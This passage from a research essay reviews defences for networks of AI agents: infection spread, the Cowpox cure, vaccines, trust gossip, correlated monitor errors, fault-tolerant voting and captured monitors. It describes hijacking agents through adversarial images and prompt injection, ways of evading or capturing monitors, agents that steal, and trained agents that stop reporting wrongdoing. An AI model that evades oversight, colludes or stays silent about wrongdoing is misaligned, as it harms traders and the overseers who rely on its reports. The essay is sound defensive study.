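| 2 seconds | about 180 | about 33,000 |
| 5.3 seconds (50 systems in 30 seconds) | 7 | 50 |
| 10 seconds | about 3 | 8 |

ALIGN's target would be adequate for the cascade in its example but far too slow for the faster threat it warns about. The target also has to cover every infected agent. At the faster speed, if the monitors isolated only the original seller after 15 seconds, about 180 other agents could keep spreading the behaviour. The number of infected agents would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 during the regional hubs' vote alone, which ALIGN expects to take one to three seconds.

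Slowing the spread may be easier than speeding up the response. If the market limited how many new contacts an agent could message each minute, and this stretched the doubling time from two seconds to ten, only eight agents would be infected after 30 seconds. The limit would work without a detector, but it would also restrict an honest seller that suddenly attracted many new customers.

Some systems have responded much faster than ALIGN's target, but on easier problems. *Adaptive Cybersecurity Architecture for Digital Product Ecosystems Using Agentic AI* (Olayinka, Jeswani and Iloh, 2025) proposes monitoring agents that run beside cloud services. Each agent learns its service's normal behaviour, shares information about threats, and gives users and devices trust scores that change with their behaviour. When it classifies an event as dangerous, it can slow a process, cancel an access token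 or quarantine a container (a packaged program that runs separately from others).

The researchers tested the system for 72 hours on a simulated cloud network. The threats were ordinary cyberattacks, including misuse of the services' interfaces and an insider moving from one part of the network to another. The monitoring agents took an average of 220 milliseconds to act, compared with 540 for a centralised machine-learning system and 750 for an update to a fixed firewall. The agents detected 87% of the threats, and 91% of their alarms were correct. A standard machine-learning classifier detected 76%, with 83% of its alarms correct, and a set of fixed rules detected 58%, with 71% correct.

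These times cannot be compared directly with ALIGN's target of 15 to 30 seconds, which includes detection, because Olayinka and colleagues measured from the moment the system detected an anomaly. Misuse of a cloud service may be quick to detect, but a fraud hidden in a friendly negotiation could take several messages to recognise. The base-rate problem applies here too, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct in a market where attacks were rare.

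Press coverage overstated the result. Razzaq (2025), in *This AI Research Proposes an AI Agent Immune System for Adaptive Cybersecurity*, reported that the agents were about 3.4 times faster than traditional centralised systems. They were about 2.5 times faster than the centralised system, and the 3.4 figure matches the comparison with the firewall update (750/220). Razzaq's headline also gives an overhead of less than 10%, but overhead is not one of the three key measures Olayinka and colleagues name, which are detection accuracy, response time and the ability to adapt policies.

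In the test of adaptation, after repeated misuse of login details from one location, the system created a rule restricting access from there without asking an administrator. In the wholesale market, a rule like that could stop a gang of thieves within a second but also cut off every honest trader in the same city.

*Bio-inspired Agentic Self-healing Framework for Resilient Distributed Computing Continuum Systems* (2026) reports recovery times closer to ALIGN's target. Its system, ReCiSt, uses language models to repair faults in computer networks. It recovered within tens of seconds, using at least 10% of an agent's processor time. That is fast enough for a fault that doesn't spread, but too slow to contain an infection that doubles every two seconds.

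### A cure that spreads like the virus

Monitors could also fight an outbreak by releasing something that spreads faster than the infection. Cowpox, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is based on this idea. It shares its name with the mild disease people once used to protect themselves from smallpox.

The agents in the simulation talk about images. Each keeps a small album, and a retrieval system chooses the image that best fits the agent's character and recent conversations. The agent sends this image to its partner with a question, and the partner answers and saves the image. The attacker plants an altered image that the retrieval system ranks above all others and that makes the model give harmful answers. Those answers enter the agent's memory and make the retrieval system more likely to choose the same image.

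The defender controls only a few agents. Each uses a language model to check its own answers, and makes a "cure" if an answer looks harmful. The cure is a harmless image altered to rank slightly above the virus, so when an infected agent receives it, the agent's retrieval system picks the cure instead. The agent then behaves normally and passes the cure to others. The remaining agents need no new software, because the defence uses the same preference for highly ranked images that the attack exploits.

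The defender can make a cure from a separate harmless image or from the virus itself. The second method can recover useful information if the attacker built the virus from a normal picture. In a test with 200 viruses, the agents' answers about the repaired images scored 0.82 to 0.87 out of 1 for shared wording with their answers about the originals. Their answers about the unrepaired viruses scored 0.01 or less.

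Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the cure eventually reaches every agent. Let c be the share of cured agents, ε the probability that a cured questioner cures its partner, and η the probability that an infected questioner reinfects a cured partner. In a simplified version of the simulation,

dc/dt = ½[εc(1 − c) − ηrc]

The infected and cured shares cannot add up to more than 1, so r is at most 1 − c. The cured share therefore grows at a rate of at least ½(ε − η)c(1 − c). If ε is greater than η, this lower bound is positive until everyone is cured, and the infected share falls to zero.

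The proof assumes that the population is large, that agents never forget the virus or the cure by chance, and that someone has already made a cure. The simulation violates the second assumption, since each agent remembers only its last three conversations. The proof also sets no limit on how long the cure takes to work, so an attacker may do all the damage it wants first.

Wu and colleagues also argue that every virus has a cure. They reason that a cure should always be easier to make than a virus, because a virus has to rank highly and cause harmful answers, while a cure only has to rank highly. This is plausible but not quite a proof, because a cure must also avoid causing harmful answers itself.

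The main experiment had 128 agents, of which the defender controlled four, and lasted 64 rounds. The attackers used two ways of altering images, each at two strengths. The results were dramatic by the end:

| | **Without Cowpox** | **With Cowpox** |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Highest share infected at one time** | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| **Share infected at round 50** | 94–99% | 0–3% |

Even with Cowpox, the virus had infected between 84% and 92% of the agents at least once by round 32. A market where this happened would return to normal behaviour, but if each infected agent had emptied one account, curing the agents would not return the money.

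Increasing the number of defenders to 16, or one agent in eight, cut the highest infected share to about 40%. When Wu and colleagues increased the population to as many as 512 agents but kept only four defenders, the peak came later and was higher. Whoever protects the market therefore has to add protected agents as it grows, but may never need to protect most agents.

The published figures for one attack without Cowpox show 61% of agents infected at round 16, but only 44% ever infected by then. Both cannot be right if they describe the same run, but the gap between 3% and more than 90% at round 50 is too large for this inconsistency to change the main result.

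Cowpox also worked with a mediocre detector. With one check per image, the detector was right 84.7% of the time, with 2.8% false positives and 12.5% false negatives. With three checks, it was right 89.1% of the time, but false positives rose to 7.9%. Each set of figures adds up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the images rather than true error rates. If half the images were harmless, the detector wrongly flagged almost 16% of those after three checks. These errors did little damage in the simulation. Only four agents made cures, a mistaken cure was harmless, and a defender that missed a virus would probably meet it again. Monitors that isolated agents on the same evidence would do far more damage.

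Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker obtained the cure, turned it into a new virus and released it after 64 rounds. The second outbreak was much smaller than the first, partly because the cure already ranked so highly that the attacker struggled to outrank it. In another experiment, the agents used a mix of two models and two retrieval systems. The virus spread less well among them, and Cowpox worked almost as well as before.

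All of this happened in a single simulated environment, and Wu and colleagues expect that other systems would need a different version of the cure. Sellers in the wholesale market might exchange text, use several kinds of memory and share no retrieval system. Their owners might also object to a defence that changes what their agents remember. A cure spreads in the same way as a virus, so a market that allowed cures would need a reliable way to block viruses.

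### Vaccines and their cost to cooperation

Vaccinating agents before an attack avoids Cowpox's late start. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested vaccination in a simulated laboratory with seven cooperating agents. An attacker took over one agent and used it to steer the group towards a harmful result. Malicious instructions passed through several agents in turn, so an agent could become infected without communicating directly with the compromised one.

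They compared two kinds of defence. One added a general safety instruction to each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave agents a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. In Shen and colleagues' terms, both are rule-based because neither changes the model's weights.

Each defence had a passive form, which taught agents to refuse malicious instructions, and an active form, which also taught them to help stop the spread. In the market, for example, a buying agent with the active form might refuse a suspicious request and then warn the other buyers.

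In the epidemic model, refusal lowers β. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, agents would have to refuse more than 75% of the infectious messages they would otherwise obey to end the outbreak. Warnings could do more, because each agent that recognises the attack may protect others that have not yet encountered it. But mistaken warnings can also spread, a problem Kephart did not solve in his design for a kill signal.

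*Multi-Agent Security Tax* measures robustness by the share of runs in which the group did not produce the harmful result, and cooperation by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions. The defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but they tended to make agents less cooperative. The researchers call this trade-off the security tax.

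The tax matters because most unusual requests are harmless. In a made-up example, the market's agents receive 10,000 unusual requests a day, 20 of them malicious. A vaccine that made agents refuse an extra 5% of the harmless requests would block about 500 of them a day to stop at most 20 attacks. That could be worthwhile if one attack could bankrupt a trader, but not if the attacks only wasted a little time.

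A group could also score perfectly on the robustness measure while several of its agents were still infected, as long as they failed to cause the harmful result before the run ended. In a market that never closes, those agents would have more time. False memories also complicate later audits of the agents, because the record would contain attacks that never happened. The market's staff would need a separate list of planted memories and would have to keep it from attackers.

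*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the security tax as an observed trade-off and discusses several other ways to control what passes between agents. GUARDIAN represents agents' contacts as a network that changes over time, and flags dangerous patterns in it. BlockA2A gives agents verifiable identities and keeps a shared record of their messages, so that operators can withdraw an agent's access. According to the survey, controlling these exchanges at scale without hurting cooperation or assuming that some agents are trustworthy is still an open problem.

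### Trust scores and gossip

Agents can learn which other agents to avoid even when they cannot assume that any are trustworthy. *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence) combines this kind of learning with immune-inspired detection. Its system is probably the closest to mutual monitoring of those tested so far, because every agent judges the agents it deals with and shares its opinions.

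Each agent repeats a control loop in which it monitors its partner's behaviour, analyses it, plans what to do, acts, and updates what it knows. The analysis uses a version of the dendritic cell algorithm, which adds up signals of danger and safety. When enough signals have accumulated, the agent calculates a danger score, k, by subtracting the weighted safety signals from the weighted danger signals and dividing by their sum. The score runs from −1 (completely safe) to 1 (completely dangerous).

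The agent then adjusts its trust in the partner. It keeps one running total, α, for good behaviour and another, β, for bad behaviour (this β has nothing to do with infection), and its trust is

T = α/(α + β)

Each new danger score k adds σ(−ck) to α and σ(ck) to β, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and c controls how sharply the agent reacts. With c = 4, a buyer that starts with α and β both equal to 1 has a trust of 0.5 in a new seller. If the seller gets a danger score of 0.5, the buyer adds 0.12 to α and 0.88 to β, and trust falls to 0.37. After ten such dealings, it is 0.18.

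A buyer that has little trust in a seller avoids risky deals with that seller. The system multiplies the danger of a deal by 1 − T, where T is the buyer's trust in the seller, so the same warning signs count for much less when they come from a trusted seller. This prevents one strange message from ruining a good relationship.

Agents spread these opinions by gossip. At regular intervals, each agent picks another at random, and the two exchange tables of how much they trust everyone. Each then updates its table to a weighted average of the two. If one buyer trusts a seller at 0.1 and another trusts it at 0.9, and they give both opinions equal weight, each ends up at 0.5. After many exchanges, the group should reach a shared opinion without a central authority.

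The agents also train their shared detector without revealing their private data. They send encrypted updates to a central server, which combines them and decrypts the result. The framework is therefore not fully decentralised, despite its use of gossip, and an attacker who took over the server could interfere with every agent's detector.

Darabi and colleagues compared their framework with four others: MADDPG and MAPPO, which train groups of agents through rewards; H-MAS, which organises agents in a hierarchy; and AutoAgents, which creates specialised agents for a task. They used ten language models and tasks that included programming, mathematics and translation. In one test, they altered agents' messages with a probability of 20% by swapping words or adding negations. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

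| **Framework** | **Drop in performance** | **Share of the loss recovered** |
|---|---:|---:|
| Darabi and colleagues | 4.8% | 93.4% |
| H-MAS | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| AutoAgents | 29.1% | 12.5% |
| MAPPO | 62.1% | 0% |
| MADDPG | 65.0% | 0% |

Across all ten models, the new framework lost between 4.8% and 10.5% of its performance and recovered at least 83.7% of the loss. But Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that the other systems do not explicitly deal with this kind of failure. The comparison therefore shows that some protection is better than almost none, but not whether gossip works better than a single well-designed monitor or the safety instructions that Peigné and colleagues tested.

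A second experiment is more informative about mutual monitoring because it removed parts of the trust system one at a time. The researchers replaced one agent with a malicious one that tried to mislead the group. Without trust scores, the group identified the malicious agent in 18% of runs, and the agent steered the group's decisions in 65.4%. With trust based only on each agent's own experience, the group identified it in 73% of runs, and it steered decisions in 15.2%. When agents could gossip, those figures were 94% and 1.5%. Sharing opinions therefore worked much better than judging alone, at least against one malicious agent.

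Some of the results need checking. The full system's drop in performance and recovery are exactly the same in this experiment as in the test with altered messages, although the faults were different. In another comparison, using a cooperative cooking game, the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on the easiest level 4% of the time with the game's standard set-up and 72% with the new framework. The standard group had no faulty agents, so better protection from them seems unlikely to explain such a large gain, and other parts of the framework may be responsible.

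The four measures of resilience also leave out false accusations. In one illustrated run with eight honest agents and two malicious ones, trust in the honest agents rose above 0.9 within 15 rounds of gossip, while trust in the malicious ones fell almost to zero. That is encouraging, but anyone running a market would need to know how often the group came to distrust an honest seller with unusual habits.

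Darabi and colleagues admit that the trust scores adapt badly to change, because old evidence never expires. If the seller in the example above behaves well in 1,000 dealings, each with a danger score of −0.5, the buyer's trust in it reaches 0.88. If the seller then turns dishonest and the next 100 dealings each score 0.5, trust falls only to 0.81, and it would take 1,000 bad dealings to bring it back to 0.5. Meanwhile, the buyer would discount most of the danger signals because they came from a trusted partner. The researchers suggest letting old evidence fade, which would help against gradual change but not against a single large theft. They leave coordinated attacks by several agents to future work.

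### Agents that are harmful from the start

Cowpox and the laboratory experiment model hijacked agents. The cloud study models attacks on software services, and ReCiSt deals with faults. None of these includes an AI agent that deviates because of its own aims.

The malicious agent that Darabi and colleagues planted comes closest to a misaligned agent. It misleads the group without anyone attacking it during the task, and the others have to identify it from its behaviour. But the researchers assigned it that role and gave it no reason to hide its aims, whereas an agent preparing a treacherous turn would have one.

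The difference affects containment as well as detection. Most of these defences are designed for harm that starts in one place and spreads. But suppose 1,200 of the market's 4,000 agents run on the same model, and training has given them all a tendency to steal account details when sales are low. If sales fell across the market, all 1,200 could start stealing at once without exchanging any messages. Isolating one of them would protect its customers but would not stop the other 1,199.

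A cure like Cowpox would not help either, because these agents would have no planted image to displace. Trust scores might eventually expose them, and a spending limit on each agent would reduce the damage in the meantime. To stop the thefts completely, the market would have to suspend every agent that ran on the model, including those that had not yet done anything wrong.

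## Are many monitors safer than one?

If some of the market's monitors run on the same model as the thieves, they may not flag the thefts as wrong. Yet the main argument for mutual monitoring depends on having many monitors. Yamakawa claims that evading many monitors is multiplicatively harder than evading one, to the extent that they detect problems independently, meaning that one monitor's failure to notice a fraud doesn't change the chance that the next will notice it.

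Suppose ten monitors each miss 20% of frauds. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same fraud is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that 10% of frauds fall in a blind spot that all ten share, perhaps because none of them learned that an offer of a refund can be a trick. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 11% of the other frauds. The chance that all ten miss a fraud is then

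0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

or one in ten. That is a million times worse, although each monitor, tested alone, would get the same score as before.

| **Monitors** | **All miss, if independent** | **All miss, with the shared blind spot** |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

With the blind spot, a second monitor is still well worth having, but a fourth adds almost nothing. The 10% figure also holds only if frauds fall in the blind spot by chance. A thief who discovered the blind spot would commit only frauds of that kind, and all ten monitors would miss them.

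### How alike are the errors?

The closest measurements come from tests in which language models answer exam questions or judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second dataset, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

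Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. This gives little reason to trust the market to catch fraud, since a good fraud is also designed to look like the right answer.

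Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. The researchers refined this older measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Upgrading every monitor in the market could therefore make each one better and the group less diverse.

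Studies from 2026 express the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), they provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Methods that weight votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

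*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included three of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ten judges made from five smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were less accurate but more independent. Two other 2026 studies found similar limits: *SynthAVE*, which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, and *RoPoLL*, which compared 13 judges on three datasets.

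| **Study** | **Judges** | **Average correlation** | **Worth in independent judges** |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 models | 0.49–0.71 | at most 1.4–2.0 |

The invented blind spot is realistic by this standard. Two of those monitors both miss a fraud 11.1% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.44, so the ten are equivalent to exactly two independent monitors. However, Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also doesn't give the chance that all the monitors miss a case, which depends on how the errors cluster. Judging sentences is also a different task from detecting fraud, so the figures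 for real monitors could be better or worse.

Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, and combining six leading models with five open-weight ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On a safety dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models from different companies. On the general test, though, those three scored higher than the mixed group, 93.3% to 91.5%, because the weaker judges made more errors.

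*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites work in which combining models produced less than half the gain expected if the models were independent. The paper treats a difference in vendors as weak evidence of independence, because the companies train on overlapping data and test their models in similar ways.

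A group can even do worse than its best member. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests a different rule for the market, in which a single flag is enough to stop a seller. But under that rule, one monitor's mistake would stop a seller who had done nothing wrong.

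### False accusations

Suppose the ten monitors are independent after all, and each misses 20% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest sellers. The results depend heavily on how many flags the market requires before it acts.

| **Flags required** | **Frauds missed** | **Honest sellers wrongly accused** |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 9.6% |
| 2 | about 1 in 240,000 | 0.43% |
| 3 | about 1 in 13,000 | 0.011% |
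| 6 | 3.3% | about 1 in 5 billion |

The one-in-ten-million chance of missing a fraud therefore applies only if the market acts on a single flag, in which case it would accuse almost one honest seller in ten. Requiring two or three flags would be a much better compromise. With a simple majority rule, the market would almost never accuse an honest seller, but it would miss one fraud in 30.

Shared errors also undermine this compromise. All ten monitors might misread the same 0.5% of honest sellers, perhaps because those sellers use an unusual dialect. In a market with 4,000 honest sellers, all ten monitors would then flag the same 20, who would be wrongly accused under every rule in the table.

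Kim and colleagues found something like this in a simulated job market. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Part of the difference is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But an applicant misjudged by one model could not count on the next for an independent second opinion, and an honest seller misjudged by one model would have the same problem.

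*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that more sensitive monitors, which missed less misbehaviour, tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54, though a few models did fairly well on both. Most monitors were best at catching safety and permission violations and much worse at catching flattery and biased reasoning, which they often missed.

### Fault-tolerant voting

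The monitors considered so far make only honest mistakes. In computer science, a Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may do anything, such as telling one monitor that a seller is honest and another that the same seller is a thief. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI models on each important decision and acting only when enough of them agree. ALIGN's regional hubs would vote in a similar way.

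A group of n monitors can tolerate f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

so one liar requires at least four monitors, two require seven, and three require ten. The rule follows from two requirements. First, the group has to be able to decide even if the faulty monitors refuse to vote, so it cannot require more than n − f votes. Second, any two sets of voters large enough to decide must have an honest member in common, because an honest monitor will not vote both to isolate a seller and to leave it alone. Two sets of n − f voters share at least n − 2f members. Up to f of these may be faulty, so n − 2f must be greater than f. With four monitors and three votes required, any two winning sets share at least two monitors, and at least one of them is honest.

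This guarantees that the honest monitors reach the same decision, but the decision may still be wrong. In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of the five AI modules in a self-driving car identify an object as a plastic bag and outvote the fifth, which identifies it as a person and votes to brake. If the object is a person and the four share a flaw, the vote overrides the only module that could have prevented the accident. deVadoss and Artzt recommend building the modules with different designs, hardware and training data, but the measurements above suggest that much of the correlation would remain.

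*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) explains that the mathematical guarantee assumes a limit on the number of faulty members, not independence between them. In a group of ten, the limit is three. If one flaw makes all ten misjudge a seller, the limit is exceeded and the guarantee no longer applies. The flaw can be outside the models, since ten completely different monitors could all read the same payment log after a thief had altered it.

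He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the theory to monitors that follow every rule of the vote and still approve something harmful. If an attacker controls f monitors and e of the others make the same mistake, a wrong decision can collect f + e votes, so the number of votes required must be larger than f + e. In a group of ten that requires seven votes, three attacker-controlled monitors and four mistaken ones are enough to isolate an honest seller.

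The market could require nine votes instead, but then two captured monitors could protect any thief by refusing to vote. He and Yu therefore count monitors that fail to support a correct decision separately from those that support a wrong one, and outline how to estimate both numbers from cases with known answers. Until an operator has such evidence, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) recommends treating the errors of monitors from one model family as highly correlated, and possibly identical. Ten monitors running on the same model might then count as one vote.

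Monitors that discuss a case before voting also become less independent. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example of five agents, each wrong 30% of the time. If they first average their views, they all cast the same vote, and all five are wrong 16.3% of the time. This is better than one agent's 30%, but five agents that voted without talking would all be wrong only 0.24% of the time. A unanimous vote after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. The gossip system that Darabi and colleagues tested also averages opinions, so a seller's bad reputation across the whole market might come from one buyer's mistake.

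### Peer k-oversight

A vote can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) imagine three agents voting at the same time, by majority rule, on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it, so no single agent could have saved the cat by voting differently.

An alternative, peer k-oversight, requires every harmful outcome to have at least k responsible agents. An agent is responsible if, at some point before the harm, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm no matter what the other agents did.

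The paper explains this with factories that dump waste into lakes. The first example has three factories and three lakes, A, B and C. Factory 1 can use A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. When all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is responsible.

Taking turns solves only part of the problem. If factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses B, factory 3 can save the fish by choosing C, and is responsible if it chooses A. But if factory 2 chooses C instead, factory 3 will kill fish whatever it does, and nobody is responsible in this sense. Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company removes this gap in responsibility, because that company can always use the two lakes factory 1 didn't choose.

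The second example has six factories, which also take turns. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as factories 1, 2 and 3, so each lake is connected to four factories, and its fish die only if all four use it. Three AI agents control the factories: Red has 1 and 4, Amber has 2 and 5, and Green has 3 and 6. After the first three factories act, at most one lake contains two loads of waste. The fish there will die only if both remaining factories connected to that lake use it too. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent could refuse, so both are responsible if the fish die. The arrangement therefore provides two-oversight.

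Two agents could achieve the same thing. If one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other controls 4 to 6, either can put one load in each lake. No lake can then receive more than three loads, whatever the other agent does. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if any division of the decisions provides k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. With only three factories, for example, no division provides two-oversight.

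The same idea defends against collusion, in which agents secretly cooperate against the people or rules they answer to. A system with (k + 1)-oversight can withstand k colluding agents, because at least one agent outside the plot can stop it. For example, the market could require a buyer's agent, a payment agent and a monitor to all approve every large transfer. If two of them colluded to steal money, the third could still block the transfer.

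The result on the minimum number of agents is a useful correction to the argument that more monitors make a system safer. In terms of the power to prevent harm, a hundred monitors that can only send reports add less protection than one that can refuse a payment. But the theory does not cover whether an agent will recognise harm. If a forged invoice deceived all three agents, they would all approve the theft, and the market would lose its money even though all three count as responsible under the theory.

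With vetoes, a single captured monitor could also block every large transfer. If the market's definition of harm includes wrongly blocked payments, the other two agents cannot prevent that harm, so the three vetoes no longer provide even two-oversight.

### Who watches the monitors?

Monitors are attractive targets because they have power over other agents, and they are exposed because they must read what dishonest agents write. A thief could hide a prompt injection for the monitors inside a sales message to customers.

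Yamakawa replies that the other monitors will notice a defector, which is right in the simplest case. Suppose one captured monitor out of ten starts accusing honest sellers in a market that requires seven votes to act. The accusations fail, and after a few weeks the monitor has a long record of accusations that no other monitor supported. deVadoss and Artzt suggest isolating or restarting a module that the others keep outvoting. They compare this to the Space Shuttle, whose four synchronised computers could vote off one that disagreed.

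The reply fails if the same attack hijacks most of the monitors. If eight of the ten run on one model, a message that hijacks one of them will probably hijack all eight. Those eight would then have enough votes to isolate honest sellers, and they could also treat the other two monitors as defectors.

It is also weak against a monitor that defects quietly. A captured monitor might check 3,999 sellers properly and ignore the thief that controls it. The others would see it miss a few frauds, but honest monitors miss 20% of them. Even if it missed five in a row by the same seller, that could be a blind spot for the seller's methods. The defector does little damage as long as enough other monitors flag the thief, but if they are one vote short, its silence lets the thief escape.

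A shared blind spot creates the opposite problem, because a monitor that is right when the rest are wrong looks the same as a defector. Suppose nine monitors classify a new kind of fraud as normal trade and the tenth keeps flagging it. Under the rule for outvoted modules, the market would switch off the only monitor that detected the fraud.

Monitors may also be too lenient towards agents like themselves. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers and found that all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from a more capable Llama model. These were exam answers, so it is uncertain whether a monitor would also excuse misconduct by a similar monitor.

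ALIGN's local guardians can act before other monitors object, so a captured guardian could cut off a competitor's customers during its busiest hour. Other monitors might discover and reverse the abuse, but the competitor would already have lost the sales.

The market's staff could reduce several of these risks by testing the monitors with cases whose answers they know. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share, and then deciding how to count their votes. The staff could plant 200 staged frauds and 200 unusual but honest deals, then see which monitors fail on the same ones. This would expose many shared blind spots, and it might show that a dissenting monitor was right. A captured monitor would still pass if it recognised the tests or protected only a single real seller. To catch such a monitor, the market would depend on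 other monitors to notice the defector and report it.

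## Will AI agents report one another?

Few experiments test whether a monitor that recognises a fraud would report it. The agents that Darabi and colleagues studied exchanged opinions about one another because their software made them do so at regular intervals. In a market that relied on mutual monitoring, a buyer's agent that noticed a thief would have to interrupt its own task to file a report, possibly about an agent it deals with every day.

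The best evidence on whether AI agents would report one another comes from a training experiment and a real attack, both from 2026. In each case, agents recognised wrongdoing much more often than they reported it.

### Training agents to succeed as a group

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any other copy's reasoning and actions. They all receive the same reward, which depends on how well the company does its task, regardless of who did the work.

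During training, the agents learned to pay more attention to one another. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% towards 60%. Some reviews were useful. In one betting task, an analyst found that a colleague's model lost money, and the chief executive stopped the trading.

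These agents could therefore see what the other agents in their group were doing, and often checked. To find out whether they would also report a problem to people outside the group, the researchers ran three tests on ten versions of the model, saved between step 50 and step 200 of training. They ran each test 30 times on each version.

In the takeover test, groups of eight agents worked under a human committee and could use an override to end the committee's control. None of the 2,400 agents in the 300 runs used it, although about nine in ten or more considered it in their reasoning. In every run at step 50, at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector-general. From step 100 onwards, agents reported to the inspector or appealed to the committee in at most two runs in 30. Having so few reports is less worrying than a failure to report a crime would be, because no agent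 used the override and so there was no takeover to report.

In the whistleblowing test, AI agents playing engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. One wrote that the product was a known fire risk and that it would "rather forfeit the bonus than sign off on that". At least 99% of the agents refused to sign at every stage of training, but many did not tell the regulator.

The third test imitated the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other agents playing a part for the researchers pressed the group to join an attack on a simulated hosting service to get credit for work they had not done. The group never joined. At step 50, an agent reported the plan to the team running the evaluation in 77% of runs. The rate fell to 20% at step 100, to between 0% and 3% from step 150, and to zero from step 186.

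| **Test** | **Took part in wrongdoing** | **Reported at step 50** | **Lowest level** | **Reported at step 200** |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Takeover | No agent | 100% of runs | at most 7% of runs | at most 7% of runs |
| Whistleblowing | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | No agent | 77% of runs | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |

For most of the cyberattack test, the agents noticed the problem but stayed silent. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs. That figure fell to 70% at the end of the test, at step 200.

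### Why did the reports stop?

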